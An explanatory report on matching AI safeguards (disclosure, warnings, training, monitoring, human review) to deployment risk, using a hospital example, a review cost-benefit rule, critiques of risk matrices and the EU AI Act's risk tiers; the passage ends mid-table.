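# Scaling user disclosure and human oversight of AI to deployment risk

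## The measures, the people involved and the main terms

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to write text, answer questions and advise on decisions. Increasingly, they also hand over whole tasks to AI agents, systems that act on a computer or network with little human direction. All these systems make errors. An organisation using one can tell people that they are dealing with AI, warn them how it goes wrong, train them, monitor the system as it works, or hold back its output until a person approves it. Each measure takes time, money or attention, so lawmakers and companies generally require more of them when the stakes are higher. The stakes are how bad the harm from an error would be, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. Many laws sort uses into risk tiers, each with a fixed set of safeguards.

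A hospital might use one language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write and answer questions, for three jobs that involve different people. Office staff use it to draft internal notices about matters such as rotas and parking. It answers messages that patients send through the hospital's website. In the emergency department, it reads the notes staff make when patients arrive and ranks the patients by urgency.

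### Four roles

The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies an AI system, here the company that sells the model. The operator is the organisation that uses the system for a particular purpose, here the hospital. A user works with the system or reads its output. An affected person is someone whose life the output influences, and who may never see the system.

| Job | Users | Affected people |
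|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal notices | The office worker who asks for the draft; the staff who read the notice | Staff whose working day the notice changes |
| Answering patients' messages | The patient who wrote; any nurse who checks the reply | The same patient |
| Ranking emergency patients | The triage nurse, who decides the order of treatment | Everyone in the waiting room, none of whom sees the ranking |

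The meaning of "operator" varies between sources. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer" and uses "operator" as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some others. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, uses "operator" for the individual who supervises the system. An organisation can also hold two roles under the Act. For example, a hospital that had a system built and put it into service under its own name would be both a provider and a deployer.

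A measure that helps one of these parties may not help another. The provider's instructions for use inform the hospital, but patients do not read them. A warning on the triage nurse's screen may help the nurse catch a wrong ranking, but the patient benefits only if the nurse acts on it. Telling patients that AI helped to rank them gives them a reason to ask for a second look, but it does not reduce a nurse's excessive trust in the screen. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must arrange competent human oversight, notify workers, report risks to the provider and the authorities, and inform people when they use AI to help make decisions about them.

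One person can also hold more than one role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws attention to agents that ask their user for permission as they work. The user, who wants the task finished, then also has to stop the agent from doing damage.

### Five measures and how each should prevent harm

Research on safety warnings offers a useful way to think about all five measures. In *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) treated a warning as a message that a person must pay attention to, understand, believe, feel motivated to follow and finally act on. The warning can fail at any of these stages. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor (2008) applied the idea to computer security and added two conditions: nothing may interfere with the message before it reaches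 the person, and the person must be capable of acting on it.

The most common form of disclosure is identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with AI or reading its output. Cranor would class it as a notice, which informs people about what something is and leaves them to judge. To benefit from it, the patient who writes to the hospital must see the line about AI, understand it, draw a conclusion (perhaps that no nurse has read the message) and act on that conclusion, such as by phoning the ward. If the hospital offers no number to phone, the notice informs the patient without making them safer. Affected people who never use the system have more steps to take. They must learn that AI had a part in a decision, ask for a review, and find someone with the authority to change the outcome.

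A warning goes further than disclosure because it describes how the system can fail or mislead. For it to work, the triage nurse must notice it, understand it, believe that it applies to the patient at hand, think checking is worth the time, know how to check, and do so. The first step fails when messages appear so often that people stop noticing them. The last step can also fail. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found that people who read that a chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less, but the label did not reliably weaken the chatbot's influence on their judgment. Cranor reports that warnings specialists see a warning as a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove.

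Education and training take place well before any danger arises. Education here means teaching the people who use a system, including the public, and training means preparing staff for a particular job with it. In both, the learner must understand the lesson, remember it weeks later (which Cranor calls retention), recognise when it applies, even in a case unlike the course examples (transfer), and act on it. A warning that appears on the screen at the right moment largely avoids the transfer problem, because the user does not have to work out when it applies.

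Monitoring can lead to changes in the system itself, whereas disclosure, warnings and training leave its output as it is and depend on what people do with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, define post-deployment monitoring as tracking how AI systems perform and what effects they have in real use, gathering users' feedback, and making improvements. For this to prevent harm, the hospital has to record what the model did, someone has to review the record and recognise a fault, and a person with the authority to correct or withdraw the system has to hear of it in time. Unless the monitoring is live, it helps only later patients, not the one hurt by the first error. The methods are still unsettled. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, recorded repeated calls for further guidance in a report based on three workshops and a literature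 review.

The last measure is required human intervention, a rule that a person must act before an output takes effect. For this to stop an error, the system must wait while the case goes to someone with the knowledge and time to examine it. That reviewer must spot the error, have the authority to refuse the output, and use that authority, and the refusal must then hold. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reduce the reviewer's part to two requirements. The reviewer must understand enough to see that action is necessary and have enough causal power to carry it out. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a reviewer stops, and it cannot be determined from a review requirement alone.

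### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, a model drafts a reply to a patient, and a nurse must press "send" before it goes out. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. In the same example, replies go straight out while a nurse follows them on a screen and can halt the next one.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. An established scale of automation levels obscures this by making them look only a small step apart. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. If the nurse leaves the desk for ten minutes, the replies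 pile up at level 5 but all go out unread at level 6.

A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate even when it has become routine, so "in the loop" describes a person's position, not how closely they are paying attention. Baum and Laux state that the right position is not enough without the capacity, information and authority to use it. They also show that one person can hold several positions in relation to the same machine. The driver of an automated car may have to confirm each lane change (in the loop), while the car chooses the route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can set its thresholds beforehand.

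They define being on the loop broadly, to include watching live, reviewing logs periodically, and setting limits in advance. Reviewing logs can improve only later outputs. More commonly, the phrase means only live watching, and periodic review counts as monitoring. Most research on these arrangements concerns high-risk work, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts the gate-and-switch distinction, predicts that many more people will oversee AI agents in less critical tasks.

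### Oversight and control

"Human oversight" is a loose term. Gaube and colleagues apply it both to a radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report and to a designer who follows a system's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think this looseness is harmful because a law or standard can require oversight without anyone knowing what would meet the requirement. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, such as fixed limits, an approval step or a shutdown procedure. They use "oversight" for measures that either come after the event or belong to management and policy. These detect failures, correct them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones.

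In the hospital, a nurse's approval of each reply is control, while a monthly audit of sent replies and a complaints procedure for patients are oversight. Manheim and Homewood add that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. For example, an alarm that goes off when the model starts to rank unusually many patients as non-urgent prevents no harm unless someone can suspend the ranking.

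The line between control and oversight is less clear than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood themselves discuss a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspection is control if management counts the inspector as part of the production system, but oversight if it counts the line and the inspector as two systems. They also classify live human monitoring as "active oversight", although its only purpose may be to trigger a control. The practical test behind the terms, whether a measure can act before the harm is done, is more reliable. Sometimes a measure doesn't need to act that early, since a bank that finds a fraudulent payment soon enough can reverse it. In other cases no person could act in time, as with a fuel injector, which works too fast for anyone to supervise.

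EU law does not distinguish oversight from control. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, headed "Human oversight", requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to follow its operation, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. Manheim and Homewood would call the last two control.

### Kinds of reliance

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, as when a model ranks a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent and the nurse leaves the patient waiting. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, and the patient may die as a result. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when it is not, as when a nurse accepts nine correct rankings and overrules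 a tenth that is wrong.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the idea that these are opposite failures to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called them misuse and disuse of automation. The same paper cautions against inferring reliance from trust, since people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, ties appropriate reliance to the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough to measure this ability, because a nurse who accepts every ranking agrees every time without having to judge whether any of them is correct.

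Experimenters therefore often have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter, which look like this for a triage nurse:

| Nurse's first ranking | Model's ranking | What the nurse does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first ranking | Correct self-reliance |
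| Right | Wrong | Switches to the model's | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the model's | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first ranking | Under-reliance |

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the top half of the table in which the nurse keeps the first answer, and relative AI reliance is the share in the bottom half in which the nurse switches. Suppose the nurse starts out right against a wrong model 20 times and keeps the first answer in 15, and starts out wrong against a right model 30 times and switches in 12. Relative self-reliance is 15/20, or 0.75, and relative AI reliance is 12/30, or 0.4. This nurse over-relies in 25% of the cases where that is possible and under-relies in 60% of the others. A warning that made the nurse more suspicious of all the model's advice might raise relative self-reliance but lower relative AI reliance, so a study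 that reports only over-reliance can make a measure look better than it is. The method also requires the nurse to give an answer before seeing the advice. On an ordinary shift the nurse sees the model's ranking straight away, so the hospital has no first answer to compare.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking it enough. Article 14 mentions it by name and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Over-reliance is an error that this habit can produce. A nurse who confirms every ranking without opening the patients' notes shows automation bias even if all the rankings on that shift are right.

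## Why safeguards should rise with the stakes, and where the argument is weak

If the hospital's language model puts the wrong date in a parking notice, a colleague will probably point it out within hours, but if it ranks a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, the patient may die before being treated. Few people would want the hospital to guard equally against both errors. The usual view is that safeguards should be proportionate to the stakes, which have several components.

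### What makes up the stakes

Severity is how bad the harm is for a person who suffers it, and likelihood is how often it happens. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that likelihood depends on which event one counts. Suppose one reply in 10,000 harms a patient and a hospital sends 20,000 replies a year. The chance that any given reply does harm is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does during the year is about 86%.

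The number of people reached also matters, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every case of a certain kind, whereas different staff would tend to make different mistakes.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those people can reverse only with effort or compensation, and those nobody can reverse. Two actions with the same content can differ in reversibility. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count drafting an email as reversible but sending one as irreversible.

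The hospital pays for the nurse's time, but patients suffer most of the harm from a wrong ranking. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on safeguards.

Finally, an error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. A model that underrates one group's symptoms may affect thousands of patients before anyone sees the pattern, and by then some of the harm is permanent.

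| | Internal notices | Patients' messages | Emergency ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance or a missed shift | Serious illness, if a reply plays down a symptom | Death, at worst |
| People reached | Everyone who reads the notice | One patient per reply | The patient and others in the queue |
| Reversibility | A corrected notice usually suffices | A second message may arrive in time | Often irreversible |
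| Who bears the harm | Staff | The patient | Patients who never see the ranking |
| How soon someone would notice | Within hours | When the patient gets worse or writes again | When the patient collapses, or never |

The table leaves out likelihood because the hospital can learn it only by testing the model and recording its errors.

### The argument for proportionality

The argument has four premises:

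- Safeguards cost time and attention.
- The harm from an error differs between uses.
- A safeguard prevents more harm where more is at stake.
- An operator can know the stakes before choosing the safeguards.

If all of these hold, an organisation with limited staff can prevent more harm by moving effort from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones.

Few people dispute that safeguards take money and time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers' time as a queue, in which each extra minute spent on one AI draft makes other tasks wait longer. In that model, review is worthwhile only when the risk of error exceeds a threshold.

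Applying strict safeguards to everything could also make the most dangerous uses less safe by using up reviewers' attention. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), people may review less well when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. For example, a nurse who had to approve every parking notice could have less attention left for a message about chest pain.

Official bodies have accepted that safeguards should rise with the stakes. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, found that a tiered approach has the benefit of keeping obligations proportionate to a system's risks and capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, and recommends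 human decisions at set points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### A rule for when review pays

American negligence law has a simple formula for weighing a precaution against the harm it might prevent. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose.

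Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if B is less than P × L. Hand added that the danger varies with place and time, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He also accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

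The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, as if the precaution always worked. In the barge case, having an attendant aboard would have prevented only part of the loss. Hand thought the men handling the lines would have ignored an attendant's protests, so the barge would have broken loose anyway. But an attendant could have noticed the leak and called the nearby tugs, which had pumps. The court therefore reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision.

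A rule for human review of AI output needs to allow for the same limitation, which is the purpose of the catch rate. It also needs to count the harm reviewers do when they overturn a correct output. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording these unnecessary changes separately from the errors reviewers correct and the errors they accept.

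Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through and d the catch rate. Let c be the cost of one review, f the chance that the reviewer wrongly overturns a correct output, and M the cost of doing so. On average, review prevents a loss of p × d × L per case. It costs c every time, and in the share of cases where the output was right (1 − p), it costs a further f × M on average. Review therefore pays when:

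**p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × M**

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent rule to decide which of a model's predictions to send to an expert reviewer. It describes the reviewer by a single accuracy figure, so d is that accuracy and f is one minus it.

Suppose an AI system recommends payments and 2% of its recommendations are wrong. An error that goes through costs $50,000, a review costs $10, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 1% of correct recommendations, at $500 each. On average, review prevents a loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $50,000, or $600 a case, and costs $10 + (0.98 × 0.01 × $500), or $14.90. The table compares this with a much weaker reviewer, and with a use in which the reviewer is perfect but errors cost only $20.

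| | $50,000 error, 60% caught | $50,000 error, 13.6% caught | $20 error, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected loss without review | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 |
| Loss that review prevents | $600 | $136 | $1 |
| Cost of review | $14.90 | $14.90 | $2 |
| Residual loss | $400 | $864 | $0 |

Even a perfect reviewer is not worth $2 a case when 5% of outputs are wrong and each error costs $20, because the operator would spend $2 to save an average of $1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard cost-loss model, in which review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. Here that threshold is $2/$20, or 10%, which is twice the actual error rate. A safeguard that cost less than $1 a case might still be worthwhile.

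The direction of the error matters as well. In Yu and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether a river will be warm enough to harm salmon. They treat missing a dangerous day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of safety should be reviewed when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of danger when that chance exceeds about 33%. By the same reasoning, the hospital should check a "non-urgent" ranking much more readily than an "urgent" one.

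Operators can also choose how much review to do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as a reviewer of AI-written drafts, counting 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each missed error. Checking everything took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. Using those figures, a single lookup saves time once the error rate passes about 1.6%, so at an error rate of 2% a single lookup is worthwhile but a full check is not.

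The effort needed to check work varies greatly between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting fields from documents, where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, with tasks that require judgment, where it may take nearly as much. An AI tool can be worth using for the first kind of task even if people check everything it produces.

### When worthwhile review is not enough

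In the $50,000 example, review is worth its cost if the reviewer catches more than about 1.5% of errors, so a reviewer who catches only 13.6% still clearly passes the cost test. When the stakes are high, almost any review passes this test, so passing it is very weak evidence of safety.

The residual loss, p × (1 − d) × L, is more informative. It rises from $400 to $864 a case as the catch rate falls from 60% to 13.6%. Over 10,000 cases, the system makes 200 errors, of which the better reviewer misses 80 and the weaker one about 173. If the operator can accept a residual loss of at most $100 a case, neither reviewer is good enough. The operator would have to raise the catch rate to 90%, or keep it at 60% and cut the error rate to 0.5%. It could also reduce the possible loss, for instance by capping payments. If it can do none of these, it should not use the system for this purpose.

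The calculation depends on a measured catch rate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people overseeing a coding agent and found that how well they detected defects varied substantially between tasks, while their confidence stayed about the same. R-BED gives no credit for human oversight unless someone has measured its catch rate by planting errors at a realistic workload.

Safeguards may also fail to prevent more harm where more is at stake if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors there. If the possible loss is ten times larger but the reviewer catches only a tenth as many errors, review prevents no more harm than before. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of a tool that detects tumours from patterns a doctor cannot see. The doctor may be unable to verify its findings. Yu and colleagues show that sending cases to a reviewer raises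 accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their test, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time.

Adding a reviewer may also weaken other protections. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A provider or operator that can blame the reviewer has less reason to improve the system. Higher stakes therefore justify more protection, but more human review is not always the best way to provide it.

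### Duties that do not depend on expected loss

A serious objection to proportionality is that some duties do not depend on expected loss. Suppose a city uses a model to decide appeals against $20 parking fines. The review rule implies that nobody should check its decisions, but a person whose appeal fails may still be entitled to reasons and a way to contest the decision. A hospital that lets patients believe a nurse wrote an automated reply may also wrong them, even if the reply is accurate. On this rights-based view, adding up losses is the wrong method, partly because it lets savings for many people outweigh a serious wrong to a few.

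EU law contains a limit of this kind. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any restriction of a right to be proportionate and to respect the essence of that right. No benefit, however large, can justify a restriction that violates this essence.

Expected loss also treats rare disasters and frequent minor harms alike. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million and a 10% chance of losing $1,000 both have an expected loss of $100. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not work this way, since it bans certain practices without weighing how likely the harm is. They call its approach "severity-first" because lawmakers consider how bad the harm would be before they consider how likely it is.

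American constitutional law is a counterexample, because it sometimes weighs costs even when deciding what procedure a person is owed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) concerned a man who wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits. The Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error, the probable value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government, which correspond closely to L, p, d and c in the review rule. It decided that he had no right to a hearing beforehand, partly because such decisions usually rest on medical reports, so a hearing would add less than in a welfare case. It also noted that people who won later would receive back payments.

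Even after this balancing, the recipient still received notice and reasons, could see the evidence and reply to it, and could have a full hearing later. The Court also recognised that a wrongful termination might cause hardship in the meantime, which shows that repaying the money does not reverse all the harm.

A common reply to the rights-based objection is to combine a fixed minimum with safeguards that rise with risk. NTIA records one commenter's proposal for a "baseline plus" system, in which every AI application meets some basic standards and riskier ones meet further obligations. Gasiola and colleagues add that people can compare how seriously different uses interfere with rights without putting a price on each right. But courts do sometimes set a price, as when an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred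 to another country.

According to this reply, expected loss can help decide how much protection to add above the minimum, but what belongs in the minimum is a moral and political question. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) notes that risk-based laws can differ on whether they accept any compromise of rights.

### Stakes that the operator did not expect

Proportionality also assumes that the operator knows the stakes in advance, which is difficult with a general-purpose tool. A patient may describe chest pain to the hospital's parking assistant, although the hospital never intended it to answer medical questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure of an agent beforehand, because designers build agents for flexible use.

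Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of the range of uses. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly one million actions that agents took through its general-purpose service. Most were low-risk, and Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The riskier groups included retrieving medical records and responding to fire emergencies. Anthropic could not always tell whether such actions were real or part of a test, so a provider may know even less than the operator about how much harm an error would do.

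One reply is to rate each request or action separately, rather than the tool as a whole. A message about chest pain could go straight to a nurse while the tool continues to answer questions about parking. The operator can also limit what the tool can access, so that even an unexpected request cannot lead to certain kinds of harm.

Another reply is to assume high risk whenever a system's input is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues tested this by treating any prediction outside the range of the training data as having at least a 50% chance of being wrong. When they moved their model to ten other river stations, the safeguard flagged every case for review. This produced the lowest costs at eight of the stations, but only when reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. This approach is a useful fallback, but it can send reviewers far more cases than they can handle.

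Missing data is also a problem, because an operator that has seen no errors may assume there are none. Lonkar shows that the upper limit on the risk stays above zero even after a test with no errors. For example, 300 independent cases without an error are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, if each error costs $50,000, the expected loss is $500 a case. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company collects little data and then assigns zero probability to harms it has not observed. Using a cautious upper estimate instead would give companies a reason to collect more data. Htin recommends requiring operators to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would help establish how often they occur.

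### Small harms at scale

Low-stakes uses can add up to a great deal of harm. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects can build up. Assessing one post at a time would miss this.

Reviewing every case can be a poor use of money even when the total expected loss is large, so the review rule seems less open to the same criticism. For example, ten million cases a year, each with a 5% chance of a $20 error, would produce an expected loss of $10 million, but reviewing them all at $2 each would cost $20 million.

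The more cases a system handles, the stronger the argument for safeguards whose cost does not rise with each case. If the operator could halve the error rate by spending $500,000 on monitoring and fixing the system, it would save $5 million a year. The calculation must also include cumulative harm, because many small errors that affect the same person, or that consistently fall on one group, may do more harm than the sum of the individual losses. A proportional approach can account for this as long as the operator estimates the total harm from a use as well as the harm per case.

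### Problems with risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of estimating losses. The matrix is a table that combines ratings for frequency and severity into a level such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, the ratings can be worse than random.

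Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, use Cox's simplest case, a matrix with two levels of frequency and two of severity, to show how a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.45 and a severity of 0.3 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it as low risk. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.7 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it as medium risk. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.135 for the "low" risk and 0.035 for the "medium" one.

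Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were generally rarer, which is the pattern that can lead a matrix to misrank risks. The matrix still separated the low and medium risks correctly, although the risks it labelled "low" differed by a factor of 1,000. It misranked risks only when the researchers added hypothetical hazards based on the pattern in the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. Another limitation, listed in an international standard they cite, is that a matrix cannot show how many low risks add up to a medium one. A company could therefore rate each of its AI uses as low-risk without noticing that together they do serious harm.

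*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) favours replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. These would avoid the ranking errors, but they need estimates of probability and loss, which operators often lack for AI systems. A precise figure based on a guess could be as misleading as a coloured cell in a matrix. Operators can still use a matrix to sort AI uses at first, as long as they calculate expected and residual losses wherever they have the data.

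## How laws and governments sort AI uses by risk

A government that wants stronger safeguards for riskier AI uses needs a way to sort uses by risk, and it can rarely calculate an expected loss for each. EU lawmakers wrote a list of high-risk uses, while the Canadian government has its departments answer a scored questionnaire about each system. The same tool can therefore face strict requirements in one place and light ones in another. The sorting falls mainly to the company that supplies the system in the EU, and to the department that uses it in Canada.

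### The EU's four levels

*AI Act*, the European Commission's introduction to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses are legal, but providers and operators must meet many requirements. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50). All other uses are minimal-risk, and the Act adds little for them beyond a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4).

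The hospital's three jobs would probably fall into three risk levels. Drafting notices is minimal-risk, and answering patients' messages is limited-risk. Ranking emergency patients is high-risk because the Act lists emergency triage systems as a high-risk use. The levels can overlap, so a high-risk chatbot must also identify itself as AI. If the messaging tool started diagnosing patients, it might count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk too.

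Separate rules cover the language model behind all three jobs. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The newest ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, bans the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers an ordinary image generator, but only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A provider can therefore keep an image generator legal by adding safeguards, though it is much harder to escape high-risk status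 that way.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The text of the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways in which a system becomes high-risk.

To count as high-risk through the product route, an AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission reads the assessment condition broadly, so it could cover more products than businesses had assumed.

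The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that shortens the wait for a lift would be a safety component if a fault could open the doors between floors, but not if the worst it could do was send the lift to the wrong floor.

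The amendment removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The other route is the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The table gives examples of the uses in each.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
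| Critical infrastructure | Safety in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions; evaluating learning; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Selecting job applicants; managing workers |
| Essential services and benefits | Deciding eligibility for public benefits; scoring people's credit; pricing life and health insurance; prioritising emergency calls |
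| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence; assessing the risk of reoffending |
| Migration and border control | Assessing asylum, visa and residence applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe as exhaustive. Under the draft, credit scoring is high-risk when the system evaluates a person, but not when it evaluates only a company. If a bank assesses a company's owner because the owner is backing the company's loan, the Commission still treats the company as the borrower, so the owner gets none of the high-risk protections.

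A system's risk category can also depend on whom the user is working for. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system does not fall under law enforcement. If the police delegated some of their work to the firm, it would be acting on their behalf, and a system for a listed use would be high-risk.

### Who classifies a system

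The provider must classify its system before putting it on the market, and national authorities supervise the classification. It depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers some control over the classification, which the European Commission tries to limit. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission considers those uses part of its purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote it.

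An operator can also legally become the provider. Suppose the hospital sets up its language model to rank emergency patients, even though the supplier has clearly ruled out medical uses. The hospital has changed the model's intended purpose, so it takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier would normally have to give the hospital technical documentation, details of known failures and access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital could then have the heaviest duties and very little of the information it needs to meet them.

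Human review does not lower a system's risk classification. For example, the supplier of a triage tool cannot take it out of the high-risk level by requiring a nurse to confirm each ranking. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and that human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Lowering the classification would also mean assuming that reviewers catch a certain share of the system's errors, when nobody had measured that share.

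Splitting a system into parts does not lower its risk classification either. For example, one program might extract symptoms from emergency patients' notes while another ranks the patients by those symptoms. The first program might look like simple data processing, but the Commission would assess the two together because their joint output influences the triage decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through a series of linked actions.

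### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the Commission interprets narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
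|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing finished benefit checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
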